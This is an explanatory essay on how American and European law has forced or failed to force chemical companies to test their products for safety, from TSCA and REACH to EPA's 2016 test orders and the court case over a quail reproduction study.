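Lawsuits did little to fill the gap. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the company's own research may provide the proof. In 1997, Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this rule discouraged research into long-term safety.

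Wagner thinks that companies often chose ignorance deliberately, and some court records support this. A.H. Robins had been selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, for almost three years when the company's project coordinator wrote that it was "about time" to collect data on how conditions in the uterus affected the device. In 1980 the federal Centers for Disease Control asked tampon manufacturers for safety research on toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, and received almost none. The agency then isolated the cause in three to four weeks, though it had patients to study, which the manufacturers would not have had before they started selling tampons. But Johnson & Johnson had received 150 serious complaints since 1975, and by the time of a later trial it still had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection.

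Cases like these come from litigation, so they can't show how common the strategy was. The strategy could also backfire. Merrell Dow did little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and was held liable in early cases partly for that reason. Later research indicated that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all, so Merrell Dow would probably have done better to test it early.

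TSCA's legal standard gave companies a further reason to avoid testing. Until Congress changed the standard in 2016, EPA had to weigh a chemical's harm against the costs and benefits of controlling it before it could call a risk unreasonable. EPA therefore needed to know how much harm the chemical did at realistic exposures, and it lacked that evidence when a company had not tested. *The Perils of Unreasonable Risk* (Applegate, 1991) examined this standard and proposed changes to TSCA that would let EPA require industry to produce the information.

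### Making ignorance expensive

In a 1989 article about contracts, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named one remedy the "penalty default". When a contract omits a term, a court often supplies the one that most people would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes supply a term that the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. American sales law has a similar rule for quantities. A court can fill in a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it will generally not enforce a contract that omits the quantity, so the parties write the quantity down.

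Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, questioned whether penalty default rules had any theoretical justification, and Eric Posner denied that contract law contained such rules. Ayres replied that contract law did contain them and should. The dispute matters less for chemicals, because the people at risk usually have no contract with the manufacturer and could not have bargained for a test.

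Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applied penalty defaults to regulation, where the unfavourable rule is a restriction or burden that a firm can escape by producing data. One of his examples is Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986. A business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen must warn them unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. If the safe dose is uncertain, the business must therefore give a warning, whereas under TSCA the same uncertainty usually had no consequences for it. According to research that Wagner cites, companies in California cut their use and release of these carcinogens significantly more than companies elsewhere did. This is evidence that the law reduced exposure, but not that it led to more research.

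The European Union went further by making safety data a condition of selling many chemicals, as in the row of the table where an untested product earns nothing. But a penalty default works only if the regulator will enforce it. American law required toxicity data to license a pesticide, yet in 1984, 38 percent of pesticides had no toxicity information and only 10 percent had been completely tested. The gaps were especially large for older products that the law had allowed to stay on the market. Even so, toxicity data covered pesticides much better than industrial chemicals.

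A penalty default can also lead firms to run poor tests. In the worked example, a firm that chose a test incapable of finding the hazard would earn 105 − 2 = 103 if everyone accepted the result, compared with 84 from an honest test. The regulator can prevent this by specifying the test, but then it has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Laws that require AI developers to report their risk assessments without specifying the tests leave developers similarly free to choose weak ones.

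### What compulsory testing costs

The most obvious objection to compulsory testing is that it burdens small firms most, because a test costs about the same whether a company sells ten tonnes of a chemical or a thousand. Consider a product with one-fiftieth of the sales in the worked example. It would earn 2 untested. If its maker had to test it before selling it, its expected earnings would be 1.72, less than the 2 the test costs. The maker would drop the product, even though it has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The prospect of such withdrawals has been part of the justification for demanding new data on pesticides. Applegate noted the argument that owners of marginally useful products would withdraw them rather than pay for research. Some of those products are presumably no loss, but neither the regulator nor the public finds out which ones were safe.

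Inaccurate tests make this worse. Suppose the test in the example catches every hazard but also wrongly flags a quarter of safe products. Out of 100 products, it would flag 40, half of them safe. Toxicologists design screening tests to err in this direction, so a rule that treats every flagged product as hazardous could remove many safe products along with the hazardous ones. More thorough testing reduces the errors but costs far more. Wagner quotes an estimate that safety and efficacy testing for a single drug cost $231 million in the early 1990s. A later study found that about 20 percent of new drugs turned out within 25 years to have serious adverse effects that were unknown or undisclosed when regulators approved them.

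A regulator therefore has to ask whether a test is likely to provide enough information to justify its cost. Page, in *A framework for unreasonable risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, proposed weighing the cost of a test against the value of the new information, given what officials already know and what they could do about the chemical. A test is wasted if no result would change what officials do, and EPA's handling of ethylhexanoic acid suggests that even a finding of serious harm may not change it.

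By 2008 Applegate was putting less weight on new data, arguing that regulators should rely mainly on existing information and be able to act before they were certain. This approach would spare companies some tests and reduce what they gain from ignorance, since a missing study would no longer delay a restriction. It would also restrict some chemicals that further testing would have cleared.

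## 1998–2015: Voluntary testing in America, compulsory data in Europe

EPA rarely had toxicity tests for a new chemical, so its scientists estimated the danger from tests on similar ones. In 1998, EPA began asking manufacturers to volunteer data on the older chemicals that made up most of the market. The European Union instead made data a condition of sale in 2006.

### Predicting toxicity from structure

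Chemicals with similar molecules often have similar effects on the body, a link toxicologists call a structure-activity relationship. An EPA team used this link to screen new chemicals. The team estimated properties such as solubility in water from the molecule's structure, then used those properties to estimate how easily the chemical would pass through the skin, lungs or gut. It then looked for similar chemicals that had been tested and rated its concern about the new one from low to high. According to Stephenson's 2005 report for GAO, only about 20 percent of new chemicals went on to a full review. EPA did not examine most of the others again after this screening.

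EPA compared the method's predictions with real test results in a joint study with the European Community, published in July 1993. European law already required a basic set of tests on new chemicals, so EPA's staff could make predictions for 144 chemicals that companies had tested for European regulators.

| Effect | Predictions that matched the test | Hazards missed or understated |
|---|---|---|
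| Death of fish | 82% | 7% of chemicals |
| Mutations | 87% | 6 chemicals that tested positive |
| Skin irritation | 82% | 8 of 22 irritants |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 19 of 28 allergens |
| Organ damage from repeated doses | 57% | 42 of 143 chemicals |

The match rates make the method look more accurate than it was, because most of the chemicals were harmless in most respects. Someone who assumed that none of the chemicals caused allergies would have been right for 80 percent of them. EPA's staff were right for 84 percent and identified 9 of the 28 allergens, though EPA did not normally try to predict allergies or irritation.

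The EPA study did try to predict the effects of repeated doses, where its method performed worst. EPA rated 100 of the chemicals as a low concern, but tests indicated greater concern for 38 of them. The difference was slight for 23. The other 15 included six of the eight chemicals that European authorities had classified as dangerous because of repeated exposure. The study concluded that predictions could not replace repeated-dose testing.

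EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. That was true for fish, but for repeated doses EPA had understated the hazard more than twice as often as it had overstated it.

The European tests had weaknesses too. EPA said 12 of its apparent errors about mutations arose because the laboratories had used tests known to be insensitive to the chemicals in question. If EPA was right about all 12, its match rate for mutations rises to about 94 percent. The European set also relied on a 28-day animal study, which is too short to reveal cancer and was not designed to detect birth defects. EPA's staff suspected 33 of the chemicals of causing cancer and 46 of harming development, but nobody had run the tests needed to check.

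The sample was small and contained more pesticides and drugs than EPA's reviewers usually saw, which may have lowered the reviewers' score. A 2001 study by the paint maker PPG Industries also had mixed results. EPA's models predicted the toxicity of polymers to trout very accurately but were wrong about their toxicity to algae in roughly a quarter of cases.

Such predictions can only be as good as the test data behind them. EPA needed results for both safe and dangerous chemicals to improve its models, but companies generally did not have to submit tests that showed no harm.

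### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It wanted results on six basic subjects, such as short-term toxicity, mutations and harm to aquatic life. It found results on all six for 7 percent of the chemicals and none for 43 percent.

That October, EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge with the main chemical and petroleum trade associations and Environmental Defense, an advocacy group. Companies would "sponsor" their chemicals by promising to publish a basic set of hazard data. A sponsor first summarised existing studies and submitted a plan for filling the gaps. EPA and the public could comment on the plan. The sponsor then ran any tests and submitted the final data. EPA set a deadline of the end of 2004 and said it would require tests of any chemical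 that nobody sponsored.

In *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a report for Environmental Defense, Denison (2007) reviewed the results. The list started with 2,782 chemicals. EPA removed 425, mostly because companies no longer made them in such large amounts, and foreign governments took on another 193 through an international programme. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, which left 265 "orphans".

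Sponsors were slow to deliver the data they had promised. By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, they had made final submissions for 51 percent of their chemicals and had not sent even the initial summaries for 20 percent. EPA was also behind, with some of its comments on test plans more than a year overdue. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, a 2009 review, described the submissions as late, incomplete and of poor quality.

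Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the required items. They filled another 30 to 40 percent with estimates, largely through "read-across", using a test on one chemical as evidence about a similar one. EPA or Environmental Defense thought that 83 percent of the plans they reviewed needed, or might need, more testing or information. These plans were first drafts, and many sponsors later revised them.

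The rest of the data came from existing studies, more than half of them unpublished, so companies had known more about their biggest products than the public record suggested. GAO's description of firms as having no results to withhold fits new chemicals better than these. To fill much of the gap, EPA needed companies to hand over old studies rather than run new ones, and a voluntary programme could achieve that fairly cheaply.

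Environmental Defense, which had campaigned for more data, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which wanted fewer tests, arrived at similar figures for new testing. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012) reviewed the plans for 1,420 chemicals on behalf of the animal group. Their paper, *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, found that new animal tests supplied 6.6 percent of the items that would normally need animal data, while read-across supplied 55 percent and existing studies 27 percent. It also reported that EPA recommended 154 additional tests and sponsors declined 79 of them. When a sponsor refused, EPA's only option was to start writing a test rule.

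EPA had to do the same for the orphans. It proposed a first rule for 37 chemicals in December 2000, but by the time it finished the rule in March 2006 it could justify testing only 17, and it later dropped one of those. A second rule, in January 2011, covered 19 chemicals, five of which were already in the first. Denison pointed out in *A near-sisyphusian task* that EPA had therefore needed more than a decade to require basic tests on 30 chemicals. For each one it had to document, for example, that a thousand workers or ten thousand consumers were exposed, and it often had to issue separate reporting rules to get that information. EPA (2011) completed a third rule later in 2011, after concluding that only 15 of the 29 chemicals it had proposed met the criteria.

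By 2002 another 574 chemicals had passed a million pounds a year without being part of any testing programme. The industry set up an extension to cover them, but by July 2007 companies had sponsored only 40 percent of them.

A smaller programme on children's exposure had similar trouble once EPA asked for more than basic data. Companies volunteered first-stage assessments of 20 chemicals. Stephenson reported in 2007 that EPA had requested further data on five of them and that a sponsor had agreed to provide it for one. Another sponsor had declined for two chemicals it no longer made, and decisions on the other two were pending.

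The Challenge produced far more data than mandatory testing had. Sponsors completed submissions for about 960 chemicals in nine years, while EPA had required tests for about 200 in three decades. But some of the submissions had gaps. When EPA ran 755 chemicals through an automated ranking in 2006, it could not assign a priority to 36 percent of them, partly because data were missing or ambiguous. The data were also good enough only for screening chemicals, not for restricting them.

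### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals law, known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in June 2007. One of its articles is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and may not sell it otherwise. Europe had required data on new chemicals but not on most older ones. REACH put both under the same rules, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018 for the older chemicals, starting with those made or imported in the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous.

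The amount of data a company must supply depends on how much of the chemical it makes. Stephenson counted up to 22 items for a chemical at one tonne a year, 36 at ten tonnes, 48 at a hundred and 54 at a thousand. The High Production Volume Challenge had asked for 18. At one tonne the items are mostly physical properties and simple toxicity tests. At ten tonnes the company must also assess the chemical's safety, and the longer animal studies generally begin at a hundred. Like the computing threshold in European AI law, the tonnage thresholds apply without any sign of danger.

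Companies that make the same chemical must submit its hazard data together, normally through a lead company, and share the costs. If one of them has already tested the chemical on animals, the others must use that study instead of repeating it. They may also use existing data, models and read-across (data from similar chemicals) if they can justify this scientifically. Before running the most demanding animal tests, they must submit a proposal and wait for the agency to approve it, so a company can register a chemical with a proposed study instead of its results.

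This system filled the agency's database but did not ensure that the data were sound. The agency checked that each new dossier was complete, then issued a registration number. It judged scientific quality later, and originally had to do so for only 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. By the end of 2013 it had examined 1,130 dossiers from the 2010 deadline and found shortcomings in about two-thirds. It had picked many of them because it suspected problems, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower.

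German government scientists avoided that bias by screening nearly all the dossiers for chemicals made in amounts above a thousand tonnes, more than 1,800 in total. They reported in 2015 that 58 percent failed on at least one of the items they examined. They could not settle most of the others with a standard checklist, often because the company had argued that it did not need to run the usual test. In 2018 the European agency checked 286 dossiers and still found important information missing from 211.

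A company whose dossier failed could normally go on selling the chemical while the agency drafted a decision, heard the company's comments, consulted the member states and allowed time for the missing tests, which could take years. In practice, a company could enter the market with a poor dossier, which is the weakness of a penalty default that accepts any test. This gave companies a reason to stretch read-across as far as they could.

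### Pesticides and drugs

EPA has a much stronger power over pesticides than it had over industrial chemicals. Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without a licence, and since 1978 EPA has been able to demand new studies from licence holders by sending a letter known as a data call-in. EPA has to decide that it needs the data to keep the licence in force, but it does not have to show that the pesticide may be dangerous. Companies have 90 days to show that they are taking steps to provide the studies, and those selling the same ingredient can share the cost.

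If the company does not submit the studies, EPA can suspend the product. The company may ask for a hearing, but only on whether it did what EPA required and what should happen to existing stocks, so it cannot keep the product on sale by arguing that nobody has proved it harmful.

EPA has sometimes been slow to use this power. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC, the only maker of the weedkiller DCPA, to supply more than 20 studies by January 2016, including one on the thyroid glands of young animals. Several of those AMVAC submitted were inadequate, and it did not submit the thyroid study. EPA waited until April 2022 to announce that it intended to suspend DCPA. The threat worked quickly, and AMVAC delivered the thyroid study four months later. The study pointed to a serious danger to unborn babies. In August 2024, more than eight years after the deadline, EPA took DCPA off the market with an emergency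 order, the first of its kind in almost 40 years.

Drug companies face a stricter rule, because they must persuade the regulator as well as supply data. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. TSCA's 90-day notice for new chemicals later worked in much the same way. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to prove, with well-controlled studies, that it worked.

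The FDA also checks the evidence more thoroughly. Its staff review the plans for human trials before they begin, reanalyse the data afterwards and inspect some of the clinics that produced it. FDA scientists later found that, of 302 new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012, the agency had approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters in the end. Companies therefore lose sales while they repair a weak drug application, but usually not while they repair a weak REACH dossier.

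### How the regimes compare

| | Who pays for the data | What triggers the duty | If no data arrive | Who checks quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge | Companies that volunteer | The company's own promise | The product stays on sale unless EPA can justify a rule | EPA and public commenters, who cannot insist on changes |
| REACH | All registrants, who share costs | One tonne a year | No legal sale, but a poor dossier can keep its registration | The European agency, for a sample |
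| Pesticide data call-in | Licence holders, who can share costs | EPA decides it needs the data | EPA may suspend the product | EPA scientists |
| Drug approval | The company seeking approval | The wish to sell | No sale | FDA scientists and inspectors |

Companies pay for the tests in all four regimes, so who pays does not explain the differences in what regulators receive. Whether a company can avoid paying while its competitors pay matters more. The maker of an orphan chemical saved the cost of testing and faced no penalty. Under REACH, companies that sell the same chemical must contribute to the same studies.

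The number of products a law covers depends largely on what triggers its data requirements. EPA had to build a case for every chemical in a test rule, while REACH covered thousands by using the quantity a company made or imported, which the company already knew. Stephenson told Congress in 2009 that EPA could review far more chemicals if it could require tests once production became substantial. But a volume trigger is crude, because it requires a lot of data on a harmless chemical that sells well and very little on a dangerous one that sells in small amounts.

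Drug approval gets the best evidence largely because any delay in satisfying the FDA costs the company money. This system would be hard to copy for industrial chemicals. A drug has one main maker, usually protected by a patent, and sells for enough to repay years of trials. The FDA also approves only a few dozen entirely new drugs in a typical year, while companies had registered more than 21,000 chemicals under REACH by the 2018 deadline.

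### What compulsory data cost

Industry predicted that REACH would be ruinous. A 2002 study for the Federation of German Industries estimated that Germany could lose 2.35 million jobs in the worst case. The European Commission expected the law to cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years. A 2012 review for the Commission put the cost of meeting the first of three deadlines at about €2.1 billion. The Commission's forecast was too low, but Germany's job losses came nowhere near the study's worst case.

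Forecasts of animal testing varied as widely. In 2009 the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that REACH might use 54 million animals, while the European agency expected about nine million. The number depends heavily on how many companies test for effects on reproduction. Bishop and colleagues calculated that one standard reproductive study uses 1,160 animals, and that a full set of separate tests on one chemical could use almost 2,500. The High Production Volume Challenge would have used about 3.5 million animals if every chemical had been tested separately. It used about 127,000, mainly because sponsors relied on read-across and old studies.

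Those savings came from the same shortcuts that worried the programme's other critics. A regulator that accepts read-across spares animals and money but has to take more on trust. EPA could sometimes reduce this conflict by recommending studies that measured several effects in one group of animals, which needed about half as many animals as separate studies. Some sponsors ran the separate studies anyway, and EPA could not stop them because the programme was voluntary.

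Some companies respond to a demand for data by giving up the product. When Congress made EPA re-examine older pesticides in 1988, the agency sorted them into about 610 groups of related ingredients. Companies abandoned more than a third of the groups before EPA reached a decision, partly because of the cost of studies and partly because of fees and weak sales. By 2005, makers of industrial chemicals had withdrawn more than 1,700 new chemicals from EPA's review, but EPA did not record how often the reason was that it wanted tests or controls.

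## 2016–2026: Testing by order under the reformed chemicals law

In 2015 a Senate committee called EPA's testing power a "Catch 22" because the agency needed evidence about a chemical before it could require testing. James Jones, who ran EPA's chemicals office, told a House hearing the same year that "you need to know something before you compel it." In a 2023 court brief, the Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation recount this history and say EPA averaged less than one test rule a year.

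In June 2016 both parties in Congress backed a rewrite of TSCA, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. It kept the old ways of requiring tests and added easier ones.

### What Congress changed

EPA may now require testing by issuing an order to named companies, without prior notice or public comment. It may also use a rule or an agreement with the companies. Congress added a new basis for requiring information, which applies when EPA determines that the information is "necessary" for evaluating a chemical's risk. On this basis, EPA has to show a gap in the data rather than a sign of danger.

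The Act also requires EPA to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority, evaluate every high-priority one, and keep at least 20 of these evaluations under way. EPA has three years to finish each evaluation and can extend that by six months. It must judge the risk without considering cost, and must restrict the chemical if it finds the risk unreasonable. Congress removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome restriction, a requirement that had helped defeat the asbestos ban.

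Congress changed the law so that a company can no longer start producing a new chemical just because EPA's 90-day review period has run out. The company must wait until EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk.

| | Before 2016 | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a test of an existing chemical | EPA had to find possible risk, or large production with substantial release or exposure, and write a rule | EPA can find that it needs the data for a risk evaluation, and issue an order |
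| Running and paying for the test | Companies | Companies |
| Showing that an existing chemical is too dangerous | EPA | EPA |
| Choosing a restriction | EPA had to show that nothing less burdensome would be adequate | EPA considers costs but can choose a more burdensome restriction |
| EPA has not finished reviewing a new chemical | Production could start after 90 days | Production must wait |

The burden of persuasion for existing chemicals therefore remained with EPA, and a chemical that EPA has not evaluated stays on sale. For new chemicals, delay now costs the company money. Companies still do not have to send a basic set of toxicity tests with the notice, but if EPA finds too little information to judge a new chemical, it must restrict the chemical until the company supplies more. This restriction is a penalty default of the kind Karkkainen described.

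### How a test order works

EPA's second order for 1,1,2-trichloroethane shows the procedure. Companies use the chemical mainly to make plastics and petrochemicals. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane* puts annual production at 100 to 250 million pounds. EPA designated the chemical a high priority in December 2019.

A first order, in January 2021, covered harm to midges, small flies whose larvae live in sediment, and workers' exposure to the chemical. EPA then left some routes of exposure out of its evaluations if another environmental law, such as the Clean Air Act, covered them. It later dropped that policy, decided that it also had to assess animals on land, and found that it lacked data on them. On 24 March 2022 it ordered seven companies to test how the chemical affects reproduction in earthworms and birds. The order is an exhibit to the Vinyl Institute's *Petition for Review*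 (2022).

EPA had to begin with a "statement of need" explaining what information it lacked and how it had used the information it already had. Its staff had searched scientific databases, technical reports and company submissions. They had also used software to find seven chemicals with similar structures, in case somebody had tested one of those. They found data on long-term exposure in mammals and short-term exposure in birds, but none on long-term exposure in birds.

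The order named only one bird study, a 1979 experiment in which researchers injected the chemical into chicken eggs and found dead and malformed embryos. EPA conceded that wild birds would not be exposed this way, but took the result as a reason to find out what happens when birds eat the chemical over a long period. It also cited federal monitoring that had detected the chemical in water, soil, sediment and living things.

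EPA had to justify testing on birds because they are vertebrates. The 2016 Act requires EPA to reduce animal testing where practicable and scientifically justified, and to consider alternatives such as computer models first. EPA stated in the order that no approved or readily available alternative could fill the gap. It also had to explain why it had chosen an order over a rule or an agreement, and it said that an order would be faster.

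Each company then had four options:

- It could run the tests, alone or with the others.
- It could submit existing studies, or other evidence that the tests were unnecessary, within 30 days.
- It could ask for an exemption if another company was already producing the same data, and pay a share of the cost.
- It could claim that the order did not apply, if it had not made or processed the chemical for five years and had no plans to.

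Companies that chose to test had 80 days to submit a draft study plan and 110 days to submit a final one. The report on the birds was due after 295 days, in January 2023.

Companies have avoided some testing by submitting existing studies. Three months after the January 2021 orders, EPA cancelled one required test of triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant, because a company had submitted a study that filled the gap. EPA also accepted existing information in place of two tests on another flame retardant. An order can therefore bring old studies out of company files, as the High Production Volume Challenge did, but it also legally requires companies to run the test if no adequate study is found.

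### The quail case

The companies formed a consortium under the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, and told EPA they would run both tests. The Institute had already sued over the bird test.

Under EPA's protocol, a laboratory feeds the chemical to northern bobwhite quail before they breed and for an extended period after they start laying. It monitors the adults, embryos and hatchlings, then kills all the birds and examines them. EPA estimated that the test would cost $288,283. If the companies recovered that from one year's production, the price per pound would rise by 0.1 to 0.3 cents.

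The Vinyl Institute (2023), whose concerns went beyond one study, estimated that the two orders together could cost more than $1 million and noted that EPA expected to issue about 75 orders a year. It argued that Congress had struck a compromise in 2016, letting EPA order tests without warning as long as it explained in detail why it needed them. Companies could not tell from this order which studies or alternative methods EPA had considered. Two animal-protection groups, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, supported the Institute.

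EPA (2023) replied that it had described its search, that the companies could repeat it, and that having to document every irrelevant method would send the agency "on a wild goose chase". The Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation, which supported EPA, argued that the Institute wanted EPA to determine the chemical's risk before it could request the data needed to do so. They argued that this would make it harder to require testing than it had been before the reform.

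The court ruled on 5 July 2024, more than two years after the Institute sued. All three judges agreed that the order could not stand. E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* noted that they were appointees of George H.W. Bush, Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Henderson (2024) refused to give EPA the deference that courts usually give an agency's factual judgments, which EPA had requested. In 1976, Congress had told courts to look for substantial evidence in the "rulemaking record". For test orders in 2016, it used almost the same sentence, without the word "rulemaking". Although Congress had made the procedure for orders much shorter, Henderson concluded that they were subject to the same searching review the court had applied to the ethylhexanoic acid rule in 1988.

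The court then decided which documents counted as evidence. EPA had spreadsheets listing the studies and alternative methods it had considered, along with its cost estimate, but disclosed them only after the Institute sued. Henderson held that EPA could not rely on them, because courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. EPA objected that the Institute could have asked for the file earlier, but Henderson answered that this did not relieve EPA of its own duty. The court did consider public documents that EPA relied on in the order, including a 119-page description of the planned risk evaluation.

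This ruling largely decided four of the six matters in dispute.

EPA lost on its use of existing data. It argued that Congress had required a list of studies for finished risk evaluations but deliberately not for test orders. Henderson agreed that EPA did not have to list every study, but found that a single egg-injection study was not enough. The order mentioned short-term data on birds for a similar chemical and long-term data on mammals, but it did not identify either study or explain why the results for mammals could not be applied to birds. An EPA official gave that explanation in a statement to the court, saying that mammals and birds differ too much in anatomy and physiology.

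The justification for animal testing failed for the same reason. EPA's unpublished files showed that it had considered several computer models, and EPA explained in its brief why they were unsuitable. One predicted harm to aquatic species and another predicted cancer in humans. The order itself stated only that nothing suitable existed.

The Institute also argued that EPA had to require cheaper screening tests before ordering a full study. TSCA calls for a tiered process that uses "screening-level tests or assessments of available information", and the Institute read "or" as requiring both. Henderson rejected that reading, so EPA may rely on an assessment of existing data. But EPA had not shown that its assessment was adequate, because it had not explained the underlying studies or models.

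EPA said that it had to consider cost and laboratory availability but did not have to discuss them in the order. The court wanted public evidence that EPA had considered them. The cost estimate was in an unpublished spreadsheet, and EPA had no record, public or private, of considering whether laboratories would be available.

EPA won the other two disputes, which matter more for the Catch 22. The Institute said that EPA had not adequately explained why it chose an order over a negotiated agreement. Henderson accepted speed as a sufficient reason, particularly since EPA was behind schedule. The Institute also said EPA had to show that birds encountered the chemical in potentially harmful amounts. EPA replied that it could not know what amount was harmful until somebody ran the test. Henderson agreed that EPA did not have to demonstrate any particular level of exposure. The 1988 standard, which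 required a more than theoretical basis for suspecting exposure, did not apply to the new power. Judge Justin Walker did not join the opinion on these two points, so EPA won them two to one.

The Institute had also asked the court to add to the record a report by Stantec, a consultancy, which argued that similar chemicals had low toxicity and that birds' exposure was extremely low. The Institute said it could not have used the 30-day option for existing information because it did not know what EPA had already read. The court denied the request, noting that the companies could have sent EPA the report anyway or asked for more time. The companies thought this evidence made the test unnecessary, but they took it to court five months after the order without first giving it to EPA.

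The ruling probably damaged this order more than it damaged EPA's power to order testing. EPA already had most of the missing explanation in its files and could have published it in a few pages. An agency that expects close review must spend more staff time on each order, and a company can still sue to delay testing for a couple of years. But EPA no longer has to find evidence of danger before ordering tests, and a longer statement of need takes far less work than a test rule.

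### What happened to the quail test

The court struck down the order and sent it back so that EPA could supply the missing evidence. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows no replacement, but the list may be out of date because it still includes the original order.

In July 2026 EPA released its *Draft Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane*, which found an unreasonable risk to workers, who breathe the chemical or get it on their skin, but none to consumers, the general population or the environment. The draft includes risk estimates for land vertebrates that take in the chemical through the food chain. In the 2022 order, EPA had written that without toxicity data it was "unable to determine" whether long-term exposure endangered such animals. Either EPA got the data some other way or it managed without them, in which case the Institute was right that the quail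 test was unnecessary.

EPA's scientific advisers reviewed the draft in August. If the final version confirms the risk to workers, EPA will have to begin writing restrictions. *No Summer Slowdown*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes seven such drafts, all released that summer. With the extension, the evaluation of 1,1,2-trichloroethane was due in June 2023. The quail dispute can explain only part of the delay, because EPA issued the order 27 months into a process that was supposed to take at most 42.

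### Few orders and many missed deadlines

By April 2026 EPA's list contained 23 test orders covering 15 chemicals. The first, in March 2020, was for Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint and plastics. EPA wanted to know how well it dissolved and how much workers breathed in. According to JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the new data, along with information that the only American manufacturer volunteered, led EPA to change how it assessed the pigment's health effects. That is a better outcome than EPA achieved with ethylhexanoic acid.

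EPA issued orders on nine chemicals in January 2021. In March 2022 it issued further orders on eight of the same nine (EPA 2022). The other five orders concern fluorinated chemicals. Some of these five require testing in stages, so a company tests basic physical properties first and runs certain animal studies only if the earlier results warrant them.

EPA has ordered testing on fifteen chemicals in ten years, which is low even compared with the seven or so a year under the old law. The new orders often require more than the old rules did, and the count leaves out any testing that EPA obtained while reviewing new chemicals. Still, EPA has used orders less often than it used rules, although orders are easier to issue. It forecast 75 orders a year, which would have come to 225 in the fiscal years 2023 to 2025, but the list appears to contain four from that period.

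Orders shortened the first stage of the process. EPA used to need two years or more to write a test rule, while an order takes effect five days after an official signs it. Later stages can still run late. The Institute told the court that the complexity of the quail study and the laboratories' schedules would delay the report from January 2023 into 2024. EPA also added to its own work by amending the 1,1,2-trichloroethane order twice, once to correct an error and once to remove two of the companies. In June, EPA's *Rescission of Order Under Section 4(a)(2) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2022) withdrew the March order for a related solvent, 1,2-dichloropropane, and EPA issued a new version at the same time.

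GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) examined whether EPA was meeting its new deadlines. For the first ten existing chemicals, EPA published the scope of each evaluation on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. Between 2017 and 2022 it typically finished less than 10 percent of its reviews of new chemicals within the 90 days allowed. In June 2022 an EPA official told the Senate that at least half of the next 20 evaluations would not be ready before 2025.

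EPA blamed a lack of resources, mainly staff. GAO accepted that this mattered but also blamed poor planning. In March 2021 EPA assessed which skills it lacked and set hiring targets, but by the time of the audit its officials considered that assessment out of date. EPA also had no long-term strategy for recruiting, training and keeping staff, and GAO recommended that it set a timetable for producing one. EPA agreed but maintained that money was the main problem.

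Both explanations are plausible, and both resemble what GAO found in the early 1990s, when EPA had a much weaker law. In 2016 Congress removed some of the legal obstacles but also greatly increased EPA's workload. Companies must comply with a test order within months, but EPA can take years to use the results. American companies were actively using about 42,000 of the chemicals on EPA's inventory in 2022. At the minimum pace the law implies, 20 chemicals every three years, EPA would need more than 6,000 years to evaluate them all.

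### The argument over new chemicals in 2026

In March 2026 the Senate held a hearing on proposals to amend the law again. EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies was due to expire at the end of September, which gave Congress a reason to revisit the law.

The main dispute concerns two phrases in the section on new chemicals. If EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, the company may begin production. If EPA finds that it "may present" one, EPA must impose restrictions, which can include requiring the company to run tests. In ordinary English, both phrases could describe a chemical with a one-in-ten chance of proving dangerous. The Act sets no probability that separates the two findings, so the choice between them depends largely on how cautious EPA's reviewers are.

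Chemical manufacturers want EPA to clear more products. They complain that reviewers assume the worst about how people will use a chemical, and that long reviews keep new and sometimes safer products off the market. Environmental groups want to keep the low threshold for restrictions, warning that a higher one would bring back the old system, in which companies could sell untested chemicals.

GAO's figures support the manufacturers' claim about delays, but GAO traced the delays to staffing and planning, which a new legal standard would not fix. A higher threshold could shorten reviews by giving EPA less to decide, but it would also weaken the threat of restrictions, which has been EPA's best means of getting data on new chemicals. If EPA had to show that a risk was likely before restricting a new chemical, a company would again benefit from having no data.

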